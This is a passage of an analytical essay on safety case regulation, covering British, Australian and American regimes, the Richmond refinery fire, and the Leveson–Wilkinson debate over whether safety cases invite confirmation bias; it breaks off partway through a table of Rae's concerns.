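**High-rise homes.** After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017, the Building Safety Act 2022 required safety cases for blocks of flats in England that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The person chiefly responsible for the building, usually its owner or landlord, must assess the risks of fire spreading and of structural failure, take all reasonable steps to control them, and write a safety case report. When the Building Safety Regulator tells them to, they must apply for a building assessment certificate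 and submit the report.

People already lived in most of these buildings, so it was hardly practical to keep them empty until the regulator had read the reports. Owners had to register existing buildings by October 2023. The regulator began calling them in for assessment in April 2024 and planned to spread the first round over about five years, so in 2026 many residents live in registered buildings whose reports it has not yet assessed. If the regulator refuses a certificate, it can order improvements, but the refusal does not by itself make it illegal to live in the building. New buildings face stricter checks. The developer needs approval before construction and a completion certificate before anyone moves in, but neither decision depends on acceptance of a safety case report.

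The regulator began as part of HSE, and in January 2026 the government moved it into a separate body under the housing ministry.

**Offshore Australia.** Australia's system is the closest to Britain's. The national offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, must accept a safety case before a facility can operate, and normally has 90 days to decide on a new one. Australian law also treats licensed offshore pipelines as facilities that need their own safety cases, which the British safety case regulations do not require. According to HSE's guide, British law counts only the part of a pipeline within 500 metres of a platform as part of that platform, but the platform's safety case should also take account of any equipment further out that the platform's safety may depend on.

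At the five-year review, an Australian operator must submit a revised safety case for acceptance, whereas a British operator reviews its own safety case and sends the regulator a summary. The Australian regulator therefore has a regular opportunity to refuse acceptance, but it also has much more to read.

### Who does the accepting?

British air traffic control divided the work differently. According to Penny and colleagues, two of whom worked for Britain's aviation regulator, small organisations in 2001 sent their safety cases to the regulator for approval. Large ones, such as National Air Traffic Services, approved their own under procedures that the regulator had approved, and the regulator audited both the procedures and the safety cases.

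This saves the regulator from having to match a large organisation's own experts on every detail. It also means the most important safety cases may come into effect before any outsider has read them, so the regime depends on how thorough the audits are.

Penny and colleagues wanted the regulator to demand stronger evidence where a failure would be more dangerous, and to look harder at projects with inexperienced contractors, a long supply chain or a tight schedule. They could not find an acceptable way to put this in a published rule, understandably, since few companies would agree to a higher standard of proof because their contractors were inexperienced or their schedule was tight.

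Under the 1994 regulations for British railways, HSE accepted the safety case of Railtrack, the company that owned the track and signals. Railtrack then accepted the safety cases of the train companies, which were its customers and its source of income. New regulations in 2000 removed this conflict of interest by having HSE accept the train companies' safety cases directly, though the documents could stay much the same.

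### What the railways replaced in 2006

Six years later, the government replaced the railway safety case regulations. The new regulations, known as ROGS, implemented a European directive intended to make national railway systems more alike. A train company now needs a safety certificate, and a company that manages track and signals needs a safety authorisation. To get either, the company has to satisfy the rail regulator that it has an adequate safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures it uses to control risk.

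So railway companies still need a regulator's permission to operate, and still have to submit a document to get it. The old regulations required a company to submit a safety case for its operations, whereas ROGS requires it to describe its system for managing safety, and the regulator judges whether that system is good enough. Conlin and colleagues had complained that many safety cases consisted largely of such descriptions, so for some companies the change may have been smaller than it sounds.

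Meanwhile, engineers went on writing safety cases for railway signalling equipment, because EN 50129 still required them. A supplier of a new signalling system has to set out evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, and an independent assessor examines the safety case. This duty comes from an engineering standard and usually from the customer's contract, so it did not end with the 1994 and 2000 regulations.

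The law under which Britain's train companies operate stopped requiring safety cases in 2006, but the railways still use them for signalling.

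## The dispute over bringing the regime to the United States

American law has never required an oil platform or refinery to have an accepted safety case. Whether to require one became a serious political question after April 2010, when a blowout at BP's Macondo well killed eleven people, destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months.

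Some of the first calls for the British system came from the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010), an industry task force, the drilling contractors' association and the American Petroleum Institute all recommended it for offshore work. Nine of the ten international drilling contractors in the Gulf had already worked under such a regime elsewhere. Some companies then began to have doubts because they feared long delays to new wells. The House of Representatives passed a bill to require a safety case with each application for a new drilling lease, but it did not become law.

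President Obama's commission on the disaster reported in January 2011. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self Regulation* quotes its main recommendation on this subject, which combined more rules with safety cases. The commission wanted "a foundation of augmented prescriptive regulations", including rules on well design, and on top of these an approach "similar to" the North Sea's, in which companies would assess and manage the risks of each operation. Offshore Engineer's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, promoted safety cases for deepwater drilling at an industry conference that March. He also asked oil executives to support a request for $358 million in extra funding for the offshore regulator.

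By then the regulator had adopted something similar. In October 2010 it issued a rule requiring every offshore operator to have a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), which includes an analysis of hazards and how to control them. A Duke University account describes the rule as based on foreign safety case regulations, and *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) says SEMS was meant to mimic many of those regulations' principles. A second version, in force from June 2013, also required operators to consult employees.

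Hopkins counts hazard management and workforce involvement among his five features of a mature regime, so by his criteria SEMS moved the United States partway towards one. But operators could start work without convincing anyone that their plans were good enough. The regulator's director, James Watson, said in 2012 that "we will do very few audits ourselves", because he wanted companies to manage their own safety and not rely on the government.

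### The Richmond refinery fire

The next attempt concerned refineries. On 6 August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The vapour engulfed 19 employees and caught fire. All of them escaped, but about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The accident was investigated by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that can make recommendations but cannot enforce them.

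The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2013), a draft by its staff, explains that sulphur compounds in the oil had thinned the pipe over many years. California law required Chevron to analyse the refinery's hazards, but the company's analysis did not identify this kind of corrosion. Chevron's technical staff had recommended replacing the whole pipe with a more resistant material. In 2006 the company replaced only a small section, and the pipe later burst in the part left in place. State regulators did not penalise Chevron for that decision, because the law required companies to analyse hazards but did not specify how far they had to reduce the risk.

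The staff draft therefore called on California to adopt a safety case regime. It argued that a regulator enforcing a duty like ALARP could demand a better pipe without first writing a new rule about pipes, a process that can take years in the United States.

The board's chairman, Rafael Moure-Eraso, went further in *Refinery fire shows need for new rules*, an article he wrote with Richmond's mayor (Moure-Eraso and McLaughlin, 2014). They wrote that a safety case regime would have required Chevron to replace the pipe. This is too strong. If Chevron's report had rested on the same hazard analysis, it would not have mentioned the corrosion, and an assessor would have had to notice the omission. Engineers from Contra Costa County had audited the refinery in February 2011, and the board's staff found nothing about this corrosion in the audit. A British-style regulator would have had the power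 to insist on a new pipe, but it could have used that power only if it knew about the corrosion.

The board met in Richmond on 15 January 2014, before more than 150 people, many with signs supporting the proposal. Two of its three members, Mark Griffon and Beth Rosenberg, voted to send the draft back for up to 120 days of further work, and the third, Moure-Eraso, voted against. Rogers (2014), in *Richmond*, reported this as a rejection of the staff's recommendations.

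Neither opponent defended the existing system. Rosenberg told residents that they deserved something better, but she thought the safety case was a long-term plan and the refinery needed quicker remedies. She also thought the board had not had time to investigate the safety case's disadvantages. Griffon wanted evidence that the safety case worked, and more recommendations for strengthening the powers that state and county regulators already had. Richmond Confidential's *Chemical Safety Board moves to postpone vote on refinery recommendations* (2014) reports that John Bresland, a former chairman of the board, read out a letter from Leveson saying there was "insufficient objective evidence that the safety case is superior".

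The American Petroleum Institute, which had recommended safety cases for offshore drilling in 2010, now opposed them for refineries, saying they would add "complexity and uncertainty". The simplest explanation is that offshore companies expected major new rules after Deepwater Horizon, whereas refiners in 2014 still had a good chance of keeping the rules they knew. Some labour representatives worried that such a large reform would take effort away from practical changes such as higher fines and faster appeals. As an example of what needed fixing, George Miller, the local congressman, said Chevron was still using clamps on corroded pipes ten months after the March 2013 deadline regulators had set for replacing them.

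Moure-Eraso published a second article at the end of January, this time in the New York Times. *The Next Accident Awaits* set off an argument among engineers about safety cases, but it never mentions them. In it, he asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make companies adopt safer designs and chemicals. The agency would first use the Clean Air Act's existing general duty, which requires owners of chemical plants to identify hazards and keep their plants safe, and then write specific regulations to the same end. This would have strengthened American regulation without anyone submitting or accepting a safety case.

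### What California and the board did next

*Written Testimony of U.S. Chemical Safety Board Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso* (2014), given to a Senate committee in March 2014, says that California was tripling its number of specialist refinery inspectors, charging the industry for them, and would continue to pursue broader reforms, including safety cases.

The board unanimously approved a revised report, which it released that November. The draft had proposed replacing California's system, but in the final version the board called on the state to "enhance" its existing process safety rules, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014). In 2017, California introduced separate rules for refineries, which require companies to study how their equipment can corrode or crack and to consider safer designs before relying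 on alarms and procedures. These rules directly address what went wrong at Richmond, but they don't require the state to accept a safety case before a refinery operates.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board still depends on persuasion to get its recommendations adopted. In October 2026 it announced that Yenkin-Majestic, an Ohio company, had failed to carry out the recommendations the board made after a fatal explosion.

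### Steinzor's case against the regime

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, made the most detailed American argument against safety cases. She was president of the Center for Progressive Reform, which criticised the Deepwater Horizon commission for endorsing them. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she argues that the regime conflicts with American law and that the government would never pay for enough staff to run it.

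Steinzor's most important objection is to secrecy. She writes that in Britain only the company, its consultants, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative see a whole offshore safety case. In the United States, anyone can read the permit that limits a factory's pollution under the Clean Air Act or the Clean Water Act. Steinzor does not trust the regulator to check offshore documents alone, so she wants auditors, insurers, investors and campaign groups to be able to check them too.

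She also thinks British law tolerates too much danger. On her reading, a safety case may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for a worker. She contrasts this with a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, in which the court said that a reasonable person might well consider such a risk significant and act to reduce it. She also reads British law as never requiring an operator to spend more than about $1.5 million to save a life, and contrasts this with the $8.8 million at which the EPA valued a life.

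The regulator's resources were tiny for its task. Steinzor cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found 55 inspectors, equipped with "checklists and pencils", for some 3,500 facilities in the Gulf, or one inspector for every 63. She expected a Republican House of Representatives to keep those resources small.

Finally, she doubts that safety cases improve behaviour on a rig. One consultant said that a safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform typically runs to 390 to 610 pages, and she thinks that specialists far from the rig write most of it. BP had years of experience with safety cases in the North Sea, and she asks why it had not carried the safety culture they supposedly create to the Gulf. This is a fair challenge to the view that writing safety cases changes a company permanently. It is a weaker challenge to a regime that relies on a regulator's power to refuse a safety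 case, because nobody in the Gulf had that power.

Steinzor would instead have the government require the best available fail-safe equipment, train workers to use it, and prosecute companies and managers when they break the law.

### What the British guidance says

Her figures come from HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, which gives 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk to an individual that the offshore industry has typically considered tolerable. But under the same guidance, risks below this limit are acceptable only if they are ALARP, and the closer a risk is to the limit, the more rigorously the company must show that it can do nothing more. An operator that reported a risk of 1 in 1,100 and left out a cheap safety measure would fail.

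On the limit itself, Steinzor could have made her case more strongly. The British figure is for a single year. American workplace regulators usually estimate the risk from a chemical over a working life of 45 years, and a worker who ran a 1 in 1,000 risk every year for that long would have a

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁵ = 4.4%

chance of being killed. That is 44 in 1,000. Steinzor cites an American estimate of at most 10 in 1,000 for workers who spend a career at the legal limit for benzene. The comparison is rough, because the British figure covers every danger of the job and the American one covers a single chemical. Still, anyone who thinks 10 in 1,000 is too many will not be reassured by a British ceiling more than four times as high.

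Steinzor is mostly wrong about the money. The guidance values a life at £1 million and treats a measure that costs less than this per life saved as reasonably practicable. A company must be prepared to spend this much, and under the gross disproportion test it may have to spend much more. According to the guidance, the offshore industry typically used about £6 million, which HSE considered the minimum for an offshore cost-benefit analysis. Steinzor mentions the factor of six early in her article but leaves it out when she compares the two countries.

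At her exchange rate, the figures compare as follows:

| Figure for each life saved | In dollars |
|---|---:|
| British value of a life (£1 million) | $1.6 million |
| British value multiplied by three | $4.7 million |
| Typical British offshore figure (£6 million) | $9.5 million |
| EPA's value of a life | $8.8 million |

So the typical offshore figure was slightly higher than the EPA's. The table includes a factor of three because HSE's current advice to inspectors mentions a factor of up to three as a starting point for risks to nuclear workers, though it gives no formula for gross disproportion. The value of a life has also risen. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal accident to the individual at about £1.9 million in 2023 prices.

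Steinzor also overstates how much the result depends on arithmetic. The 2005 regulations removed the specific requirement for numerical risk assessment, and HSE now says that a cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument for leaving a measure out, or override good practice. But her point about who does the arithmetic still holds. American agencies usually calculate risks themselves and publish the results when they propose a rule for a whole industry, whereas in Britain each operator calculates the risks for its own platform. If the operator picks convenient estimates, as it could for the second shutdown valve, and the document is secret, only the regulator can object.

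### The replies

Supporters reply that Steinzor and other American critics are attacking a system without rules, which nobody had proposed. Hopkins calls it a misconception that safety cases mean giving up prescription. The government can keep its own technical rules, and once a company has named a standard in its safety case, the regulator can hold the company to it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's draft also described the regime as both prescriptive and goal-setting. It cited British and Norwegian regulators' lists of accepted standards, which companies must meet or exceed. The commission had proposed the same combination. This is a good answer to the fear that companies could set their own standards, but it doesn't address secrecy or staffing.

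The draft responded to Steinzor's charge of self-regulation by conceding that, without a competent regulator, a safety case would be a lifeless document on a shelf and the charge would be valid. It added that American refineries already came close to regulating themselves, and quoted a union branch that said so. The EPA's regional office had four full-time and two part-time inspectors for about 1,100 sites. They tried to visit each refinery every three years, and looked at one process for two or three days. This level of inspection is a serious weakness in the existing system, but it also supports Steinzor's view that the country would not staff a more demanding one.

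The draft says that punishing companies after an accident is not an effective way to prevent one, but a manager who fears prison may act before anything goes wrong. The threat has to seem real, though, and an accident that might happen once in 10,000 years is easy to ignore. Punishment is also compatible with a safety case regime, since breaking Britain's offshore safety case regulations can lead to prison.

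### What new laws could and could not fix

Most of Steinzor's case is about what the law should permit, who should see the evidence and who will check it, so it would still apply if every operator in the Gulf wrote a sound argument for each of its platforms. An argument might correctly show that each worker had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying that year and that reducing the risk further would cost far too much. Steinzor could accept every step and still think the law should not allow that risk. The public still could not read the argument, and 55 inspectors could not check that 3,500 facilities matched their documents. She also doubts consultants' calculations, which is an objection to the quality of the argument, and questions whether the regime has worked in the North Sea, partly because of British findings of neglected equipment.

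Congress could deal with secrecy by requiring companies to publish their safety cases, with trade secrets and security details removed. The regime depends on a regulator accepting the safety case, which doesn't require keeping it secret. The California proposal would have given workers and the public summaries, but outsiders could not have used a summary to check the calculations. Congress could also set a lower maximum for risk or a higher value for a life, and give a regulator the power to refuse permission.

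A general duty is harder to create by legislation alone. Hopkins points out that the law on offshore leases already requires companies to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, whether or not the hazards are likely to cause harm. As written, this is stricter than ALARP, yet nobody suggested using it against BP after Deepwater Horizon. Hopkins calls it a dead letter.

Staffing depends on money and politics. Britain's offshore division had 226 staff after its first year, and MPs had referred to 217 installations in 1990. At the same ratio of staff to installations, the Gulf would need more than 3,600 people, though this overstates the problem because many Gulf facilities are small and Reilly wanted safety cases only for deepwater drilling. The regulator would still need the kind of expensive experts that Hopkins describes.

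New American regulations also face a difficulty that Britain's did not. Hopkins explains that the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews proposed federal rules and expects figures showing that their benefits exceed their costs. Major accidents are so rare that nobody can easily show how many a new regime would prevent. Some of the reform would probably also need legislation, and Hopkins considered Congress too divided to pass it against the industry's opposition.

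California could avoid both obstacles by acting under state law. It had 15 refineries, 11 of them unionised, and was already using industry fees to hire more inspectors. If staffing had been the only problem, California would have been a good place to try the regime, but it chose to strengthen its existing rules.

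## Leveson and her critics: what each objection is aimed at

Nancy Leveson wrote the letter that John Bresland read out in Richmond. According to Hawkins, she is probably the most prominent critic of safety cases. She had advised the Deepwater Horizon commission and helped write its report. In a 2014 message to the safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson recalled that many people at the time thought safety cases would solve every problem. She read all she could find about them, then wrote a paper against a safety case regime in the United States.

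Leveson's 2011 paper limits "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, then turns almost at once to types of regulation. Readers who keep that definition in mind will take every criticism of safety cases as a criticism of the argument, though several concern the law or the number of inspectors.

In *Fwd*, Leveson (2014) reproduced for the mailing list the paper's account of regulation, which divides rules into prescriptive and goal-setting ones. One of her examples of a goal, from a standard for aircraft equipment, is that the chance of an undetected error about the quality of the equipment's own data must be less than 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Design rules pass on the lessons of past accidents, and she finds it hard to imagine any reason for leaving those lessons out of certification.

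Few of her opponents would disagree, and her scheme does not tie the argument to goal-setting. She was responding to John Spriggs, who worked in British air traffic control. He had written that his customers wanted safety cases long before their regulator announced goal-based rules in about 2001. In those earlier cases, suppliers argued roughly that they had done what they were told and had also dealt with the hazards they found, so they considered the system safe enough. Spriggs had asked whether the real debate was between checklists and objectives. Leveson replied that there were more than two alternatives and that regulators could combine them. She was right, but her reply does not explain her objection to an argument like his.

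### Is the argument biased?

Leveson's summary of her case begins with confirmation bias, which she thinks affects reviewers as well as authors. She goes further in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about the time of the paper, where she writes that people can find an argument for the safety of anything, even a dangerous system.

This objection is aimed at the argument, and some of her evidence is about arguments too. She reports that most of the published safety cases she has seen are incorrect. But she does not say how many she read or what was wrong with them, and an argument can be wrong because its author was rushed or did not know about a hazard. Published safety cases are also an odd sample, because companies keep most real ones confidential.

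Leveson then concludes that individual arguments will work less well than prescriptive rules drawn from experience. But evidence of bias in arguments covers only one of these two kinds of regulation. She would also need to show that people who follow rules are less biased.

On Ladkin's more precise reading, Leveson claims that, at least in the American oil industry, people working under a safety case regime are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe than people who carry out specific measures and tick them off. He accepted that this might be true. In this form, the claim does not cover British reactors or safety arguments that no regulator will ever see.

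### Who would check it?

Leveson's next two objections are about the regime. She argues that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument a company might submit, and that the American government would never hire enough of them.

On expertise, she describes an informal conversation with a European regulator. He told her that systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail, so they accepted companies' calculations that the systems would meet their targets. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

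One conversation is not much evidence, but someone who did the job was admitting to exactly what Leveson criticises. However, prescriptive rules would not have made his systems simpler. An inspector who does not understand a design can check that it has the required features, but not whether those features are enough. Leveson says that no regulator could understand a whole airliner in detail, yet she admires the way regulators certify them.

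Her staffing figures are more precise. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs. Norway's regulator had about 100 people checking compliance at 105 installations, all with a master's degree or equivalent. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations.

Rena Steinzor, who co-wrote a newspaper article about safety cases with Leveson, made the same objection, and the figures support it. Leveson says that prescriptive regulation needs fewer people, which is plausible, but she does not say how many fewer.

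### Offshore accidents and safe industries

In the paper's most disputed sentence, Leveson writes that some industries with safety cases and goal-based regulation "have experienced much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". Wilkinson quotes it and complains that she cites no source.

The sentence also leaves unclear what the rates are higher than. If Leveson means that drilling is more dangerous than flying, the gap may reflect the difference between the two activities. If she means that accidents increased after Britain introduced safety cases, she needs figures from before and after. Wilkinson says the published North Sea data do not support her, but the series he points to starts in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so it cannot show whether accidents increased when the regime was introduced.

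The campaigning magazine Hazards reported official figures from December 2010 showing that offshore hydrocarbon releases had risen from 61 to 85 in a year. Even the head of HSE's offshore division, who had praised the British system to the Deepwater Horizon commission, said he was "particularly disappointed, and concerned". Still, if releases happened independently and at a steady rate, a change this large, up or down, would occur in about one year in twenty. A single bad year shows that the regime does not prevent leaks, but it does not show that the regime causes them.

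Leveson also cites the industries with the best safety records, civil aviation and the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which do not use safety cases in her sense. Yet a few days earlier she had warned the mailing list that linking countries' accident rates to how they regulate safety is "dicey at best". She pointed out that Britain's good workplace safety record predated safety cases by a century, and that countries differ in technology, politics and culture. Industries differ in the same ways, so her warning, which is sound, weakens her own argument from aviation as much as anyone's argument from Britain.

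Leveson's firmest point on effectiveness is that supporters of safety cases had not collected scientific evidence that safety cases were better. Wilkinson agrees that there are few rigorous studies. The lack of studies is a reason not to adopt the regime with great confidence, but it doesn't show that prescription is better, because prescription lacks the same studies.

### What the Nimrod can prove

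Leveson writes in her slides that the Nimrod investigation "placed primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. This is wrong, because Haddon-Cave blamed one bad safety case and wanted the ministry to keep using safety cases. In her 2011 testimony to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Leveson was more careful, calling safety cases a major contributor to the accident.

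In the version published by the MIT Energy Initiative, Leveson uses the Nimrod to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend all their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it so. The aircraft is an awkward example because the people involved spent too little time on the argument. BAE Systems left its analysis unfinished, and others approved it without reading it properly. The Nimrod shows that a report can give false reassurance, but it is poor evidence about the regulatory regime because the aircraft had no independent regulator.

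### What Leveson would do instead

In her testimony, Leveson recommended several changes offshore. An independent body would write technical standards, as one does for aviation, because she thought it might be a mistake to leave this to the American Petroleum Institute. Oil companies would inspect one another, as American nuclear operators do through an industry organisation whose reviews affect their insurance. Each platform would have a safety engineer involved in day-to-day decisions, and workers would get better training and certification.

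She also said that the main responsibility for safety should usually lie with companies, overseen by regulators, because companies have more direct control over what happens. Cullen gave nearly the same reason for making operators write safety cases. She also noted that the commission wanted companies to have a safety management system before they could get a drilling permit. She and the regime's supporters therefore disagree less than the dispute over the term suggests. Both want technical standards, responsible companies and a condition on the permit. They disagree about whether the company should also have to argue that its platform is safe, and whether a regulator should have to judge that argument.

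For engineering projects, Leveson prefers an approach like MIL-STD-882, an American military standard. She describes it in her slides as a set of tasks, including hazard analysis, that specify what developers must do but not how. The customer chooses the tasks that suit the system and approves the developer's safety plan. The developer tracks each hazard and documents the response to it, and others review the result. That is most of what Chambers did on his underground railway. The main difference is that MIL-STD-882 doesn't require anyone to combine the pieces into an argument that the system is safe.

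Leveson also developed her own hazard analysis method, STPA. The analyst models how people, software and equipment control one another, then looks for ways their actions could be dangerous even if no part fails. For the shutdown valve, for example, the analyst would consider an operator who mistakes a real alarm for a drill and reopens the valve. According to her slides, an analysis of an American missile defence system found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that it delayed testing and deployment for six months. A joint study with Japan's space agency found problems that a fault tree had missed in a cargo spacecraft.

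These results come from the method's inventor, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily prevent accidents. But they concern the most serious weakness of safety arguments, which is that they omit hazards nobody has identified. The results are also no reason to abandon safety arguments, because engineers could use STPA to find hazards and then argue that they had controlled them.

Her later position is broader. In *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, Leveson and Thomas (2023) mostly criticize certification in general, including standards that require stricter software development. They write that "safety cannot be argued in or assured after the fact" and that engineers must design it in from the start. In their view, most software-related accidents happen because the requirements were wrong, so software can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. This objection applies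 to process standards as much as to safety cases.

Supporters can partly answer the objection about timing. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins had already rejected the idea that people produce safety cases only at the end of development, although they called confirmation bias a credible concern. Britain's defence ministry asks for several reports before equipment enters service. But the Nimrod's safety case came more than thirty years after the aircraft, so the criticism fits the example Leveson uses most.

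### How far Wilkinson's defence reaches

Wilkinson and Leveson disagreed even about the purpose of her paper. In his reply, written in December 2011 and revised in March 2014, Wilkinson says the paper does not show that safety cases are useless to regulators, and that Leveson never suggests this was her aim. But a month before his revision, she had told the mailing list that she wrote it to oppose the regime in the United States.

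He thinks most of her recommendations are sensible but says mature regimes such as Britain's and Australia's already follow them. He also thinks she leaves out the role of the regulator. Confirmation bias, he writes, is why these countries put so much emphasis on having a regulator challenge each safety case rigorously, and their regulators seem to have higher status and salaries than American ones.

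This defence of the regime answers part of the criticism of the argument, because an independent specialist has less reason than the operator to believe the conclusion. But Leveson claims that reviewers are biased too, and a higher salary does not change that. An assessor also starts from the company's argument and the evidence the company chose to include. The defence does not apply where there is no outside regulator, as with many of the safety arguments that engineers make for their customers or themselves.

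One of Leveson's criticisms of the safety case as argument is that it is difficult to provide evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson replies that prescriptive rules have the same problem, because in effect they promise that whoever follows them will be safe. Rushby makes a similar point about standards, whose writers work out a generic argument and seldom record it. Wilkinson's reply addresses the same target as Leveson's criticism, and it succeeds in showing that prescription does not avoid the difficulty.

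His description of the Nimrod as "a seriously flawed safety case model" is fair, and it means the aircraft is not evidence against the British offshore regime. But he also concedes by it that a safety case without a strong regulator can be worthless, which is close to what Leveson feared would happen in the United States. She doubts that the country would ever pay for such a regulator, and he points out that Britain and Australia have one, so they can both be right.

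Leveson and Wilkinson also talk about different countries when they discuss companies' motives. Leveson writes in her paper that regulated companies often pushed for performance-based rules, starting in the Reagan years. In January 2014 she added that, from calls she had been getting from officials, company lawyers and engineers since the paper appeared, she gathered that some American companies promoting safety cases wanted to get rid of existing standards and save money on hazard analysis. Wilkinson replies that British companies found safety cases neither cheap nor easy, and that the idea came from Cullen's inquiry. That describes Britain in 1990 well, but it does not show what an American refiner wanted in 2014.

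In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute recommended safety cases for offshore drilling in 2010 but opposed them for refineries in 2014. That is hard to explain if oil companies saw safety cases mainly as a way to avoid regulation. Even if some did, their motives would not make the regime a bad one. The danger is that lawmakers might repeal the existing rules in exchange for requiring safety cases.

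### Two weeks on a mailing list

The exchange that led Ladkin to collect his definitions began on 29 January 2014, when he shared Moure-Eraso's article about chemical plants. Martyn Thomas, a director of HSE's research laboratory, suggested that the American chemical industry might learn from Britain's combination of a safety case regime and a regulator with its own scientists. Leveson answered with her point about Britain's older safety record, and at first everyone was discussing the regime.

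Tracy White, an engineer who had written several safety cases, then objected to the idea that a safety case could replace regulation. White was referring to the report, and described it as the main means of communicating with a regulator, with sections on hazards and on compliance with good practice. Leveson said nobody had claimed that a safety case replaced regulation. She was referring to the regulatory regime when she said that a safety case implied a particular form of regulation, usually one that sets goals.

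White's better point was about the argument. White wrote that engineers used to certification tend to say a system is safe because they did tasks *x*, *y* and *z*, whereas a safety case should also explain why those tasks are appropriate and sufficient for the project. Leveson's four objections, posted later the same day, do not address this. She could have replied that whoever wrote a good standard has already explained it, but somebody still has to check that the standard suits the system.

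Chambers also cited his safety case for the underground railway. His customer's highly prescriptive standards required a safety case, so he had written one while working under prescription. Leveson replied that this was a final report, which everyone writes and which needs no special name. Her definition allowed that reply, but it also meant that nothing Chambers could say about his experience would count, because she did not regard a document written under prescriptive rules as a safety case, however well it worked. Both could have been right about everything they said, since Chambers was defending a useful report and Leveson was attacking goal-based regulation.

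Matthew Squair, by contrast, objected to the argument itself. After going back and forth on safety cases for some time, he decided against them because they are a form of advocacy. He thought people should treat the claim that a system is safe like a scientific hypothesis, and challenge it with independent methods and evidence before accepting it. Neither Chambers's well-kept hazard log nor Wilkinson's regulator would meet this objection, unless the regulator did its own tests.

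Squair supported his view with the fault tree experiments, in which people underestimated causes that were missing from a diagram. Patrick Graydon doubted that the experiments were relevant, because the experimenters had given the participants the trees. His doubt is reasonable for engineers who draw up their own arguments, but it applies much less to reviewers, who also start with somebody else's diagram.

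On 4 February, by European time, Leveson distinguished a safety case from a safety case regime and admitted that she had sometimes forgotten to use the longer phrase. She then listed quotations from the web to establish the standard meaning. Most described goal-setting law, but one said that a safety case "is not fundamentally a regulatory tool" and that oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico often prepare something similar without any law requiring it. She also wrote that safety cases are used mostly for worker safety and only occasionally in engineering development. If so, the Nimrod, a military aircraft with a safety case for its equipment, is an even less typical example than Wilkinson thought.

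The discussion then turned to the meaning of "confirmation bias". Leveson told Ladkin that psychologists did not use his narrow definition and that he seemed to have made it up. White (2014), in *Fwd*, accepted that a safety case author sets out to argue that a system is safe, but questioned whether this was confirmation bias. White also thought that the many notions of a safety case probably explained much of the disagreement.

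### Is a required process free of bias?

Chambers argued that any regulation is open to confirmation bias, because a developer always chooses what to tell the regulator, and asked Leveson how prescription would reduce it. She replied with the testable claim that following a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias". In her view, people simply follow the process, without selecting information for the regulator or ignoring negative evidence.

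Chambers replied by describing a meeting to carry out a hazard analysis, required by an international standard, for a road tunnel in Australia. A consultant led the group through a spreadsheet of standard tunnel hazards. He was an acknowledged expert but had never operated a tunnel. After about an hour a few people walked out. Chambers followed them and learned that they worked in operations and felt that nobody was listening. They told him that the most common dangerous event in Australian road tunnels was an oversized lorry hitting the entrance and dropping wreckage on the vehicles behind. The others at the meeting had not taken this hazard seriously.

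In his account, the regulator then asked whether the developer had carried out a hazard analysis and whether suitably experienced people had done it. The developer showed the regulator the hazard log and the consultant's résumé, and the regulator ticked the box. Nobody mentioned the people who had left. The lorries did get onto the list later.

The story is one engineer's recollection, and the dialogue with the regulator reads like a summary of many such conversations. Some of what went wrong was deference to an expert rather than confirmation bias. The story is still a good counterexample, because the developer followed the required process, chose what to tell the regulator and left out the negative evidence, which Leveson said would not happen.

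Better-documented cases support the same conclusion. Chevron carried out the hazard analysis that California law required but missed the corrosion at Richmond. QNX's programmers said they followed the rule on automatic checks until the company asked them for exceptions.

How much room a rule leaves for bias depends on what it requires. If the law requires a pipeline to have two shutdown valves, an inspector can count them. If it requires the crew to test the valves every month and log the results, someone can leave a failed test out of the log. If it requires a hazard analysis, the engineers have to decide whom to invite, which hazards to treat as credible and when to stop looking. Leveson is nearly right about the valves but wrong about the hazard analysis, which is one of the main tasks in the military standard she recommends.

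Leveson's 2023 article with Thomas provides further evidence against her position. She and Thomas complain that some software standards require generic activities such as "identify errors", with no guidance on how to do this or what is good enough, and that the result is "essentially useless generic checklists". An engineer who expects to find no errors could honestly complete such a checklist.

Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, it does not badly affect the engineers who check new airliners for the American regulator. Rae replied that there was no particular reason to believe it doesn't. He wrote that safety targets come from the record of earlier aircraft, and the analysis shows that a new aircraft will be about as safe. He added that no published evidence showed the analysis could distinguish a safe design from an unsafe one. Ladkin answered that the same was true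 of every engineering discipline, and concluded that confirmation bias is not a problem. That conclusion does not follow, because a good safety record could also mean that the reviewers are biased and the designs are good anyway.

### Rae's six concerns

Rae did more than anyone else in the discussion to separate the issues. He listed six concerns and noted what each depends on:

| Concern | What it depends on, according to Rae |
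|---|---|
| Companies may neglect good design and safety practice if the law only sets goals | How many rules come with the goals, and whether the regulator can spot bad practice |
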